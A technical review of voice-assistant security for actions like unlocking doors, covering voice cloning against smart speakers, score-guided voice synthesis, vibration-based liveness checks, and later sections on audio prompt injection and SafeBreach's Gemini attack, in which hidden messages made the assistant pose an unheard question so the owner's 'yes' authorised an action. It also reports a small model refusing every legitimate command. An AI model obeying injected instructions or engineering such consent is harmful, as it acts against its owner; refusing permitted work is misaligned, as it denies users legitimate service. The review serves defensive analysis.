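The protection a random phrase gives depends on how many phrases are possible. Three words chosen at random from a list of 2,000 give 8 billion possible phrases, so a recording of an old answer will almost never match. Splicing recorded words together is a greater danger. If the attacker has recordings of the owner saying 500 of the words, the chance of having all three is (500/2,000)³, or 1.6 per cent. Over fifty attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 54 per cent, so the assistant would have to limit the number of tries. Random digits would be a poor choice, because an attacker needs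 only ten recorded words to build any answer.

An attacker with live voice-cloning software can defeat the challenge by entering the phrase as soon as the assistant says it and playing the answer in a copy of the owner's voice. Relay can also defeat it if the attacker has the owner on the phone and finds a pretext for getting them to say the words. In both cases the answer still comes out of a loudspeaker, so a liveness detector could catch the attack. *VoxAnchor* (2026), which compares speech with throat vibrations measured by radar, suggests adding a challenge to the radar check in future work.

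The challenge also slows down every command that needs it. If the question and answer take six seconds, 20 commands a day add two minutes, and turning on the light by voice takes longer than walking to the switch. Two lock commands a day add only 12 seconds, though an owner standing at the door with shopping bags may still find the delay annoying.

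## Verifying whose voice gave the command

A random phrase protects the front door only if the assistant can verify that the owner is repeating it. The assistant uses speaker verification for this, but a voice match does not prove that the owner spoke the phrase. How reliable a match is depends on who else might be trying to impersonate the owner.

### What a match proves

A false acceptance rate normally measures how often a system accepts strangers who speak in their own voices, known as zero-effort impostors. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for signing in to government systems over a network, set a demanding benchmark for biometric systems, which automatically recognise people by features such as faces or fingerprints. These systems may accept at most one zero-effort impostor in 10,000 and should reject the right person less than 5 per cent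 of the time.

Suppose a smart speaker just met both limits for voices. The strength of a match as evidence is the number of times likelier a match is when the owner speaks than when an impostor does:

strength = *P*(match | owner) / *P*(match | impostor)

For a zero-effort impostor this is 0.95 / 0.0001, or 9,500. The other two rows use invented acceptance rates for an attacker with a clone of the owner's voice.

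| Impostor | Accepted per attempt | Strength of a match | Accepted at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger speaking normally | 0.01% | 9,500 | 0.05% |
| Attacker with a poor clone | 4% | 24 | 18% |
| Attacker with a good clone | 50% | 1.9 | 97% |

All three rows describe the same smart speaker, with an advertised false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000. Even if only one impostor attempt in a hundred used the good clone, the overall rate would be 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.51 per cent, which is 51 times the advertised rate. The last column assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not apply to repeated plays of the same sound file.

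Replayed recordings can be harder for a verification system to reject than a good voice clone. At its equal-error threshold, the verification system in the 2021 ASVspoof contest accepted about 55 per cent of genuine speech and 45 per cent of replays, so it was only about 1.2 times as likely to accept genuine speech as a replay.

### A test of three smart speakers

In June 2026, Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios and colleagues reported in *Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants* how an Apple HomePod Mini, an Amazon Echo Show 5 and a Google Home Mini handle different voices. They tested the devices from within a metre in a quiet living room. They tried eight kinds of request, including playing music, buying something, making a call and asking for a contact's details, but none that involved a lock.

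Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues found that, with no voice enrolled, only the HomePod responded to every request as they thought it should. The Echo placed an Amazon order without any check, or even a message to the owner's phone, and gave out the home address. The Google speaker revealed private information about the user and the user's contacts. They later write that devices without an enrolled voice allow only harmless requests, which contradicts their detailed findings.

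The companies' settings explain much of this. According to Google, anyone can get personal results from a speaker if nobody has turned on Voice Match and the person who set up the speaker allowed such results. An Echo limits purchases to recognised voices only if the household selects that option, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. A household that never enrols a voice can therefore end up with fewer restrictions, even though it might have expected the device to refuse anything personal.

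#### Checking only the wake word

The researchers then enrolled one person's voice on each device and split requests between two people, with one saying the wake word and the other the command. All three devices checked the speaker's voice only on the wake word. They accepted anyone's command after the owner said the wake word, but refused sensitive requests if somebody else had said it, even when the owner gave the command.

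If the owner says "Hey Google" and pauses, a visitor could add "unlock the front door". The smart speaker would have verified the voice that said the wake phrase, but not the one that gave the command. A test in which one person says both the wake phrase and the command could not reveal this problem.

Checking the speaker's voice only on the wake word also makes an attacker's work easier. A burglar then needs the owner's voice only for the wake word, which is short and never changes, and not for the command "unlock the front door". Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* that a fixed phrase helps a verification system's accuracy, which may be one reason to check the wake word. But NIST does not count passwords as resistant to replay, because the user supplies the same password each time. A wake word has the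 same weakness, and because the owner says it aloud, someone nearby can record it.

#### Recordings and clones

Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues next played generic computer speech, voice clones made with four tools, and recordings of the owner. For the clones, they generated only the wake word and gave the command in another voice. The table shows which wake words gave access to the sensitive requests.

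| Who or what said the wake word | HomePod Mini | Echo Show 5 | Google Home Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Recording of the owner | Accepted after a change to the playback | Accepted | Accepted |
| Generic computer speech | Ignored | Rejected | Rejected |
| SV2TTS clone | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| PlayHT clone | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
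| Coqui XTTS v2 clone | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Resemble.AI clone | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The HomePod did not respond to ordinary recordings, and the researchers suspected that it had some protection against them. A simple change to the playback made it respond. Even after passing the voice check, an attacker still needed the owner's iPhone nearby for some sensitive requests. The HomePod also ignored all generic computer speech, including harmless requests that it would accept from any human stranger.

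Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues consider recordings a minor threat because an attacker would struggle to get a clean recording of the owner saying the wake word. That may be true in a noisy public place, but at home a guest could use a phone in a pocket to record the owner saying "Alexa" several times in an evening. The test doesn't show how clean a recording has to be.

The researchers worry more about clones, because none of the speech they used to make them contained the wake words. They gave SV2TTS 13 seconds of speech, XTTS 14 seconds and PlayHT a minute and a half. Their account of Resemble.AI, the only tool that got past all three speakers, is inconsistent. They write in their description of the method that Resemble.AI required the owner to read set phrases while PlayHT accepted any speech, but in their conclusion they write the opposite. If the first version is right, the most successful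 clone needed recordings that an owner would not normally supply, though the researchers suggest that an attacker might piece the phrases together from other speech.

They tried two more tools, Speechify and Lovo, but dropped them before the test because the voices were poor. They left out ElevenLabs and two others because of cost. The HomePod's three rejections therefore involved cheap, widely available tools, and stronger ones might do better.

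The rejections are also less certain than the table suggests. Each result for a clone rests on at least ten trials, and a clone that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level). In a longer run, the researchers tried the owner's live voice and two XTTS clones, one female and one male, 50 times each. The device accepted the owner every time, the female clone twice and the male clone once. The percentages printed beside these counts do not match them. The researchers do not name the device, but so many rejections of XTTS fit the HomePod better than the other two devices.

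Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues take these counts to mean that the devices behave consistently. For a lock, 2 acceptances in 50 would be a poor result, because at that rate an attacker would have an 87 per cent chance of getting in within 50 independent tries.

A stranger next to the Echo might not need to clone a voice. When an unrecognised person asked it "who am I", it replied that saying "learn my voice" would teach it to recognise them. The stranger could then enrol and give commands. Amazon's *Create an Alexa Voice ID* gives the same phrase as the normal way to add a voice. If a household has chosen which recognised people may buy things, the newcomer should not be able to make purchases, but they could still unlock the front door if the assistant treated every enrolled voice as trusted.

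### Why some clones fail and guided attacks succeed

Kamel and colleagues describe voice cloning tools that need very little speech and can run during a live conversation, and conclude that methods for detecting fakes are increasingly falling behind. They cite several large frauds as evidence, including one in 2024 in which a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup sent $25 million after a video call with computer-generated executives. But that call deceived a person, and a verification system may still reject a voice that people believe.

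In the 2026 speaker test, the cloned voices that sounded more human to people were less successful against the HomePod. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues also ran an online game in which visitors judged whether voices were human or computer-generated. Across 890 answers, visitors were right 57 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Only 8 per cent of answers identified PlayHT's voices as artificial, compared with 27 per cent for Resemble.AI's, yet the HomePod rejected PlayHT and accepted Resemble.AI.

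An attacker may have to satisfy both. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari and colleagues, 2021) studies altered sounds meant to fool voice biometrics, and argues that they need only be plausible to a listener, such as a bank's investigator who replays the recording after a complaint. Going by the 57 per cent, a good clone would often pass that test too.

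#### Working out a voice from its scores

*Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has no recording of the victim. The attacker sends sounds to a verification system, sees the similarity score for each and uses the scores to find a voice the system will accept.

Each score reveals something about the owner's enrolled vector. In a system that described voices with only two numbers, if a sound with the vector (1, 0) scored 0.6 against the owner and one with (0, 1) scored 0.8, the owner's vector would have to be (0.6, 0.8). Real vectors contain far more numbers, and the attacker cannot see how the target system computes them. But systems trained for the same task tend to place voices in similar positions relative to one another, so the attacker can estimate the owner's vector using a different, openly available model.

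The attacker then has to turn that vector into speech. Existing voice generators did this badly. When Hwang and colleagues gave them the vector of a real speaker, the verification model often scored the result more like a different person than the same one. They therefore retrained a generator to reduce

1 − *F*(*a*) · *F*(*ã*)

where *a* is a real recording, *ã* is the generator's imitation and *F* gives the vector of each, scaled to length 1. A second part of the training kept the similarities between different speakers the same in the imitations as in the originals, which helped the attack carry over to other systems.

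They tested it on five open verification models, at the equal-error threshold and at a stricter one. The table gives average success rates and the average number of scores that successful attacks needed. The last row gives the range across the five models for an attack that always uses 50 scores.

| How the attacker searches | Equal-error threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the sound wave directly | 100% (6,300 scores) | 100% (13,600) |
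| With an existing voice generator | 97% (4,400) | 73% (11,000) |
| With the retrained generator | 100% (300) | 100% (800) |
| With the retrained generator and 50 scores | 62–92% | 17–60% |

The guided search also worked every time on two Chinese verification models, after the researchers had built a generator from Chinese speech. A stricter threshold slowed the attack and helped more against the version limited to 50 scores, but it did not stop an attacker who could keep requesting scores.

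#### Why the results differ

Hwang and colleagues' generator learned to reproduce what a verification model measures, and the attacker could use the scores to improve it. The tools in the speaker test imitate how a person sounds, without scores to guide the attacker. This would explain why a clone can sound convincing to people and still fail on a HomePod.

The test conditions also differed. Hwang and colleagues sent digital files directly to research models, so no loudspeaker or room distorted the sound, and the models had no liveness check. They sought permission to test commercial services but did not get it. Apple's system is closed, but the HomePod did not respond to any generic computer speech, which suggests that it checks for more than the owner's voice.

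A smart speaker also doesn't normally announce a score. Hwang and colleagues argue that cloud services often return one, and that somebody who controls a device may be able to read it from the software. A burglar outside the kitchen window can't get the score either way. However, the HomePod answered the real owner with "you are", followed by the name, and the Resemble.AI clone with "you sound like", which hints at a lower score.

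Hiding the scores therefore removes much of the danger. Hwang and colleagues list an earlier attack that needs only the system's decision to accept or reject each sound, a recording of the victim and at least 10,000 attempts. At ten seconds an attempt, that would take more than a day, so even a generous limit on failed attempts would stop it.

### What the companies and NIST say about voice

Apple uses voice recognition both to personalise the HomePod and to control access to it. According to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*, up to six people in a home can enrol. Guests can play music, set timers and ask about the weather. Recognised users can also control "secure accessories", and if they turn on Personal Requests, they can send and read messages, make calls and check their calendars. The HomePod may ask for approval on the owner's iPhone before carrying out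 some requests. According to Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests*, the speaker notifies the owner after carrying out a personal request, unless they have turned notifications off. An owner who is out would therefore learn of a false match only after the speaker had carried out the request.

Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* mostly describes conveniences, such as hearing one's own calendar, reminders and music. The main protection it lists is the option to accept orders only from recognised members of the household. That option does not cover digital purchases, such as films and Kindle books, or payments through Amazon Pay.

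Google's speakers give personal results when Voice Match recognises the user and otherwise treat the person as a guest. GearBrain quotes Google's warning that someone with a voice similar to the owner's might be able to send an email, make a payment or view the calendar.

NIST goes further and bans voice, stating in its guidelines that comparison based on voice "SHALL NOT be used". The guidelines allow other biometrics only in combination with a physical device that the user possesses, and the user must always have an alternative that isn't biometric. The ban appears among the rules on detecting fake biometrics, next to a requirement that face recognition include such detection. The current revision dates from July 2025, and Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* still described it as the latest a year later.

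NIST's rules cover government systems and do not bind makers of smart speakers. But under them, a voice match would not count towards signing in even if the user also held a physical key, so a voice match alone is a weak basis for opening a front door.

#### Newer assistants

The speaker test gives only limited guidance on the assistants people use at the end of 2026. The HomePod tested ran software version 16.6, and Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues last consulted the websites of several cloning tools in March 2024, so some of the tests are probably much older than the publication date. The researchers did not report results for Alexa+, Gemini for Home or the new Siri.

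The companies have kept voice recognition in the new products. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* gives the same steps for Google Assistant and Gemini for Home, and Google may ask users to set up Voice Match before they say "Hey Google" to Gemini. This does not show whether the newer software checks the speaker's voice throughout the command. Such a check matters more now that users can give follow-up commands without a wake word, because an assistant that verifies only the wake word must either trust whoever speaks next or treat everyone as a guest.

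Some protections have become weaker. Amazon's *Set Up Lock Screen Security with Alexa* describes a setting for earbuds and smart glasses that blocks answers about shopping, contacts and smart-home devices while the phone is locked, but the setting is not available with Alexa+. Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid’s birthday* warns that anyone in the room can ask Alexa+ for the household's order history, and recommends voice profiles as a partial safeguard.

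Future assistants may compare voices inside the language model. In *SpeakerLLM*, Nam, Heo and colleagues (2026) trained an audio-language model to compare two recordings and explain its decision. The model first describes the noise and echo in each recording, then compares features such as the speakers' apparent age and pitch, and finally decides whether they are the same person. The training includes pairs of different people with similar features, so that the model does not assume that speakers with similar descriptions are the same person.

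Such an explanation could help an owner understand a refusal, for example by attributing it to noise from an extractor fan. Nam and colleagues intend their work to support user authorisation, but the model's answer includes no step for deciding whether a voice is real. The model would probably answer "same person" when given a good clone.

### Matching the sound to the speaker's body

An assistant could check the whole command without relying on the sound of the owner's voice. *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (Feng, Fawaz and Shin, 2017) describes VAuth, a system that uses the vibrations speaking causes in a person's face, throat and chest. A small motion sensor in glasses, earbuds or a necklace picks up these vibrations. After the wake word, the wearable sends its signal over Bluetooth, and software compares it with the microphone's recording until the command ends.

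The software removes slow movements, such as breathing and walking, and lines the two signals up in time. It silences every part of the microphone recording during which the wearer's body did not vibrate, then divides the rest into segments. It drops any segment whose pitch lies outside the range of human speech or differs too much between the two signals. It also measures how closely their shapes agree:

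*r* = Σ *f*(*t*) *g*(*t*) / √(Σ *f*(*t*)² · Σ *g*(*t*)²)

Here *f* is the vibration and *g* the sound. The formula has the same form as the cosine score in speaker verification, but it compares two measurements taken at the same time instead of two summaries of a voice. Even a perfect recording of the owner's earlier speech does not match the vibration of the owner's throat when the recording is played.

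Checking each segment separately stops an attacker from slipping words in while the owner is talking. Suppose the owner's words have a match of 0.9 and carry 90 per cent of the energy, while the attacker's words have a match of 0.1 and carry the rest. An average weighted by energy would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and the whole command would pass. VAuth therefore scales all segments to a similar strength and discards those that match badly, so the assistant never receives the attacker's words.

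Longer commands are harder to match by accident. If a command contains *n* separate speech sounds, and *d* is the gap between the threshold and the average match for unrelated sounds, Feng and colleagues show that the chance of a false match is at most

e^(−2*nd*²)

If the gap were 0.4, an invented figure, the limit would be 28 per cent for a word of four sounds, such as "stop", but less than 1 per cent for the roughly fifteen sounds in "unlock the front door". Both figures assume that the sounds match or fail independently. They are upper limits, and the measured rates were far lower.

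#### Results and costs

Feng and colleagues tested VAuth with 18 people, who each spoke 30 commands with the sensor in each of the three positions, both standing still and jogging. When they stood still, VAuth accepted more than 97 per cent of genuine commands on average. It wrongly matched the vibrations of one command to the sound of another 0.09 per cent of the time. It accepted far fewer commands from two people when they wore the necklace, because they spoke quietly. VAuth needed no enrolment and worked for one speaker each of Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Persian, except when the Korean speaker wore the glasses.

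VAuth never matched outside speech to the sensor's signal when the wearer was silent. This covers a burglar who plays a recording or a cloned voice while the owner reads in the next room. The researchers also rebuilt the wearers' commands from the reduced set of numbers a speech recogniser uses, as an attacker might to make unintelligible commands. The rebuilt sound failed to match the vibrations in 99 per cent of 3,240 comparisons. A very loud sound could shake the sensor directly, but only from within 30 centimetres.

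Voice matching did worse in the same paper. Feng and colleagues found that an attacker who mimicked the owner could get past Trusted Voice, Google's voice check on phones at the time, within five attempts, even if the two were of different sexes.

VAuth's main drawback is that the owner has to wear a device. Feng and colleagues surveyed 952 Americans who had used voice assistants and told them about the attacks. Seventy per cent were then willing to wear at least one version, with earbuds the most popular at 48 per cent. Agreeing in a survey is easier than putting on earbuds before giving a command at home, and every other member of the family would need a device too. A successful check added 0.36 seconds on average, and the researchers estimated that a small battery would last about a week. If the owner gave two lock commands a day, a 3 per cent refusal rate would mean one refusal about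 every 17 days.

VAuth checks that the person speaking is wearing the sensor, but not who that person is. Feng and colleagues assume that the owner never shares the device. A thief who put on the owner's glasses could unlock the door in the thief's own voice. However, an owner who loses the glasses can disconnect them and pair new ones, but can't replace a voice that an attacker has copied.

A match with the owner's voice also does not show whom the owner was talking to, or stop a recogniser with a voice-triggered backdoor from adding words to what the owner said.

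More recent work tries to do without the wearable. *VoxAnchor*, for example, uses radar to measure throat vibrations at a distance. This would suit a kitchen speaker better, but it lacks the personal device that links the vibrations to a particular user in VAuth. On its own, a match between sound and radar would show that a living person in the room had spoken, but the assistant would still have to identify that person.

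## From a known speaker to a permitted action

An assistant that identified every speaker perfectly would still have to decide what each speaker may do. A household may want the assistant to refuse a genuine command, as with the eleven-year-old at two in the morning.

### A rule for authority

In their October 2026 survey of assistants built on audio-language models, Wang and colleagues split the decision into two steps. Let *x* be the sound, *c* the circumstances, such as the time of day, and *u* the requested operation. The system first infers who spoke (*ŝ*) and whom they were addressing (*d̂*):

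(*ŝ*, *d̂*) = *G*(*x*, *c*)

It then applies the household's policy *P*, which gives 1 for permission and 0 for refusal:

*â* = *P*(*ŝ*, *d̂*, *u*, *c*)

The right answer is the one the same policy would give for the true speaker *s* and the true addressee *d*:

*a* = *P*(*s*, *d*, *u*, *c*)

A security failure occurs when *â* = 1 but *a* = 0, meaning that the system grants a permission it would have refused if it had correctly identified the speaker and addressee.

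Suppose the owner may unlock the front door at any time, a guest until 10 p.m., and the child between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. All of them must be addressing the device, and nobody else may unlock the door.

| Who says "unlock the front door" | What the system infers | *â* | *a* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner, to the speaker, at 11 p.m. | Owner, to the device | 1 | 1 | The door opens, as it should |
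| The owner, on the phone to a partner | Owner, to the device | 1 | 0 | Security failure |
| The guest at 6 p.m. | Owner, to the device | 1 | 1 | Wrong person, right decision |
| The guest at 11 p.m. | Owner, to the device | 1 | 0 | Security failure |
| The child at 2 a.m. | Child, to the device | 0 | 0 | Correct refusal of a genuine command |
| A television character | Unknown voice, to the device | 0 | 0 | Right decision, although the addressee is wrong |
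| A television character who sounds like the owner | Owner, to the device | 1 | 0 | Security failure |
| The owner, with a heavy cold | Unknown voice, to the device | 0 | 1 | The owner has to find a key |

The system mistakes the guest for the owner twice, but only the second mistake lets the guest open the door without permission. How often the lock fails therefore depends on what the policy permits as well as on the error rate of speaker verification.

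The definition also has gaps. An assistant that refused every request would never commit a security failure, so the last row needs a separate count. If the parents never set a time limit for the child, opening the door at 2 a.m. counts as correct. Because *u* is the same in both formulas, the rule does not detect a recogniser that turns "lock" into "unlock". To cover that case, *a* would have to use the operation the speaker actually asked for.

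Some locks already support part of such a policy. In Google's Home app, a household can give a guest a passcode that works only on certain dates, although a code without a schedule always works. These limits apply to codes typed at the lock, not to voices. Wang and colleagues found that the software controlling an assistant's actions rarely takes account of who spoke or whom they were addressing, even when another component has determined this.

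In *Voice Agents*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request that software can execute. Some assistants start interpreting before the speaker has finished, but an owner who says "unlock the front door, no, leave it" gives a genuine order and withdraws it a second later. Xu and colleagues therefore separate detecting the end of speech from deciding to act. They also want the system to check the result afterwards and repair any mistake, although relocking the door does not remove someone who has already come in.

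### How well language models apply a policy

Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Action*, tested the second step of the rule on voice commands for cars. They wrote 202 scenarios, each with a transcribed command, the speaker's role (driver, passenger, child or unknown), whether the car had authenticated the speaker, any sign of a replay, the state of the vehicle and the functions available. A language model had to choose one of seven decisions:

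- execute the command (correct in 41 scenarios)
- refuse it as unsafe or unauthorised (57)
- ask the speaker to clarify it (20)
- require confirmation (20)
- leave the action to the driver's own hands (20)
- start an emergency response (16)
- do nothing, because the car lacks the function (28)

Whether the assistant should unlock the doors depends on who is speaking and whether the car is moving. It may unlock them for an authorised speaker in a parked car but should refuse at motorway speed. If a passenger in a parked car says "unlock all doors", the assistant should require confirmation.

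| Model | Right decision | Wrongly executed (of 161) | Wrongly refused (of 41) | Right when confirmation was necessary (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40% | 6 | 17 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 22 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89% | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88% | 2 | 0 | 19 |

GPT-4o and the two Gemini models did not differ significantly in overall scores. They recognised every emergency but correctly left the action to the driver in only 13 to 17 of 20 cases. The larger Llama model made better decisions overall than the smaller one, but wrongly executed nearly four times as many commands.

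The smaller Llama model appeared cautious partly because it refused almost anything. When Afroze and colleagues gave it only general safety advice, it wrongly executed nothing, but it also refused all 41 commands it should have carried out. Its overall score was 28.2 per cent, the same as a program that always refused would get. Detailed rules raised the score to 40.1 per cent and cut the wrong refusals to 17, but led to six wrong executions.

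Afroze and colleagues do not report separate results for speakers the car had not authenticated. The closest evidence is the table's last column, because their examples of commands that may need confirmation include an unauthenticated speaker's request to unlock the doors. The Gemini models nearly always chose confirmation when it was the right decision, GPT-4o missed a fifth of the cases, and the smaller Llama model missed them all. Not all 20 scenarios involved unauthenticated speakers, so the figures are only a rough guide.

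The benchmark also doesn't specify who must confirm a command. If a stranger in the back seat can ask the assistant to open the doors and then answer "yes" themselves, confirmation adds little protection. Both Gemini models made the right decision in only 44 of the 57 scenarios that called for refusal. Most of their mistakes did not lead to immediate execution, but when a model asks for confirmation instead of refusing, an unauthorised speaker may be able to confirm the command.

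The benchmark tests *P* but not *G* in Wang and colleagues' rule, because each scenario gives the model the speaker's role and status. A real car or kitchen smart speaker has to infer them, and mistakes in doing so add to the model's own. Suppose speaker verification mistakes 2 per cent of strangers for the owner, and the model wrongly executes 1.2 per cent of the remaining commands. The share of strangers' commands that gets through is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.012, or about 3.2 per cent.

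Afroze and colleagues wrote both the rules and the answers, so the scores measure how well a model follows their policy, not whether drivers would agree with it. They conclude that a language model should not make the final decision, and that separate software should check permissions and the vehicle's state before anything moves.

### Access control by function

Woszczyk, Lee and Demetriou (2021), in *Open, Sesame! Introducing Access Control to Voice Services*, designed a separate check for Alexa and Google Home. Their system, Sesame, transcribes a command on the user's own device, classifies which household function it would trigger, and checks whether the user has marked that function as sensitive. Sesame lets "Turn on the lamp" through without asking, but for "Open the door" it shows a dialogue box in an app and keeps the door shut until the owner approves.

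Sesame does not try to identify the speaker or check whether the voice was live. Its policy depends on *u* alone, and it relies on the dialogue box to establish the rest. A replayed recording, an ultrasonic signal and a command hidden in a song therefore all lead to the same request for approval. Woszczyk and colleagues accept that an attacker could still turn on the lights.

They trained the classifier on hand-labelled example commands from Amazon's and Google's app stores. The smallest version took up less than 25 megabytes, and transcribing and classifying a command on a phone took about a third of a second. To test the whole process, they played synthetic speech from a laptop to the phone. The classifier missed many sensitive commands because of transcription errors. For Alexa's home-security functions, it found 80 per cent of the commands with perfect transcripts but only 66 per cent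 with transcripts of the played speech.

A miss is dangerous if the assistant then interprets the sound separately. Sesame might wrongly treat "open the front door" as harmless, so no dialogue box would appear, and Alexa might then recognise the command correctly. Woszczyk and colleagues suggest that the assistant and the check could share one transcript. This would prevent two recognisers from producing different transcripts, though the classifier could still misclassify the words.

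Sesame was a single-user prototype that could not give the owner and the child different permissions. Woszczyk and colleagues assumed that the approval step worked and did not test it on people.

### When a recording becomes an instruction

People also give assistants speech that is not a command, such as a voicemail to summarise. An audio-language model generates its response from the developer's instructions, the user's request and the recording together, and nothing ensures that it treats the recording only as content to process. Training may even make the model more likely to obey commands in the recording, because it has learned to follow spoken instructions.

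If a neighbour's voicemail contains the words "unlock the front door", the model processes them together with the owner's request, "summarise this message". The neighbour was speaking to the owner, not to the device, so *a* = 0 under the rule for authority. A model that acts on the words treats them as if they had the owner's authority. AudioHijack hid such instructions in sound that seemed harmless, but plain speech can be enough to trigger the action.

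In a 2025 study, Hou and colleagues tested four kinds of injection on five models. The user's written question came with an audio clip to which the attacker had added something.

- In audio interference, the addition was a noise. After a toilet flush, a model placed an office conversation in a bathroom.
- In instruction following, it was a rival question. Asked in writing about the limitations of some software, a model answered a voice that asked about its strengths.
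- In context injection, it was a prejudiced remark, for example about women and engineering, before the model judged whether a speaker was a competent engineer.
- In judgement hijacking, a voice declared a poor recording to be the standard for top marks, and the model had to grade it.

The table shows how well the models resisted the attacks, first without and then with written instructions to ignore such additions. Percentages are the share of attacks that failed. For the other scores, the maximum of 1 means that the attack changed nothing.

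| Attack | GPT-4o-audio-preview | Qwen-omni-turbo | Qwen2-Audio | SALMONN | Phi-4-multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio interference | 26% → 28% | 32% → 30% | 10% → 15% | 64% → 68% | 19% → 21% |
| Instruction following | 3% → 5% | 92% → 98% | 10% → 32% | 48% → 75% | 94% → 96% |
| Context injection | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.43 → 0.62 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Judgement hijacking (emotion) | No score | 0.56 → 0.53 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.29 → 0.42 |
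| Judgement hijacking (sound quality) | 0.33 → 0.46 | 0.04 → 0.25 | 0.31 → 0.42 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.81 → 0.88 |

The attack in the second row is the closest to a rogue command. GPT-4o-audio-preview answered the attacker's question 97 per cent of the time, and Phi-4 only 6 per cent. Yet GPT-4o was the most resistant of the five models to prejudiced remarks, so resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to another. Written warnings tripled Qwen2-Audio's resistance to rival questions, but only to 32 per cent, and hardly affected GPT-4o.

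The score for context injection needs some care. Hou and colleagues rated each answer for harmlessness and consistency on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared the mean *m* and the variance *v* of the ratings before and after the attack:

score = 1 / (1 + |*m*before − *m*after| + |*v*before − *v*after|)

If the mean fell from 0.9 to 0.6 and the variance rose by 0.1, the score would be 1/1.4, or 0.71. But the formula measures change, not fairness, so a model that was equally prejudiced with and without the attack would score a perfect 1.

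GPT-4o's 3 per cent also has a partly innocent explanation, because people normally talk to a voice assistant and, without the written warning, the model had no indication that the spoken question came from somebody else. Hou and colleagues also used synthetic speech and models that are now old. They tested only the models' answers, and a model that answers the wrong question might still not open a lock.

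Wang and colleagues describe several defences that developers have built for text. One trains the model to separate trusted instructions from other material. Another checks whether each proposed action serves the user's original task, and a third commits the assistant to a plan before the model reads anything untrusted. If the user asks for a summary of a message, the second and third defences should prevent the assistant from operating the lock. Wang and colleagues argue that, for spoken input, a record of who spoke and to whom must also stay attached to the words until the assistant acts.

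### A real "yes" to an unheard question

As a safeguard, the assistant can ask the owner before it acts. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists a "user confirmation framework" among Gemini's defences. But SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes how an attacker could get a genuine "yes" from an owner who hasn't really consented.

The attack began with an ordinary message, such as a WhatsApp or text. When the owner asked Gemini to read out the phone's notifications, instructions inside the message entered the conversation. Google had already blocked a simpler version, in which the hidden text told Gemini to open a window the next time the owner said "yes". Gemini refused every time. But if Gemini first asked "Do you want to open the window?" and the owner said "yes", the window opened. SafeBreach inferred that the safeguard compared the owner's reply with Gemini's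 last output to check whether the reply made sense as permission.

The attacker therefore needed Gemini to ask the question in a way that the owner would miss. In one version, Gemini asked it aloud in Chinese and then asked in English whether that was all the owner needed. In another, the question appeared on the screen as the text of a link, which Gemini did not read aloud. An owner who was driving would hear only an apology for an error and the question "are you there?". Answering "yes" opened the window.

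SafeBreach also used the method to save a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and to schedule a task that read the owner's messages every evening. None of the demonstrations involved a door lock, and SafeBreach gives no success rates for the attacks that worked.

That "yes" meets all four conditions for command authenticity. The owner said it, at that moment, to the device, and the system transcribed it correctly. Speaker verification, liveness detection and a test for device-directed speech should all accept it. But a "yes" shows consent only if the question the owner heard and understood is the one the system has on record. In the second version, the record contained text that the loudspeaker never played.

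SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, which looks for malicious instructions in incoming material, had stopped the attacks, and SecurityWeek gives the same account. The change makes it harder for a hostile message to influence the conversation. Neither report describes a change in how Gemini links a "yes" to a question, so a message that got past the classifier might still exploit the same weakness. Writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that such attacks are not a problem that can be solved once and then set aside.

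SafeBreach sells security testing, so it has a reason to dramatise its findings, but Google acknowledged the vulnerabilities. SafeBreach recommends tracking every channel between the assistant and the user, including output that the user doesn't perceive. A lock manufacturer could go further and have fixed software, rather than the language model, ask "Do you want to unlock the front door?" The software would ask in the owner's language, say nothing after the question, and accept only a reply to it.

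### Voice, PIN or second device

Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for companies that connect their devices to Google Assistant, allows a spoken yes-or-no confirmation before locking a door but requires a PIN before unlocking one. It also requires a PIN for opening garages and windows and for disarming alarms.

| Confirmation | What it can prove | What can defeat it | Burden on the user |
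|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken "yes" | Somebody near the microphone agreed to what they heard | Another person, a recording, or a question the owner missed | One word |
| Spoken PIN | Somebody knows the code | Anyone who has overheard or recorded it | Remembering the code and saying it aloud each time |
| Approval on a phone | Somebody with access to the phone approved what it displayed | An unlocked phone in the wrong hands, or approval without reading | Having the phone within reach and being able to operate it |

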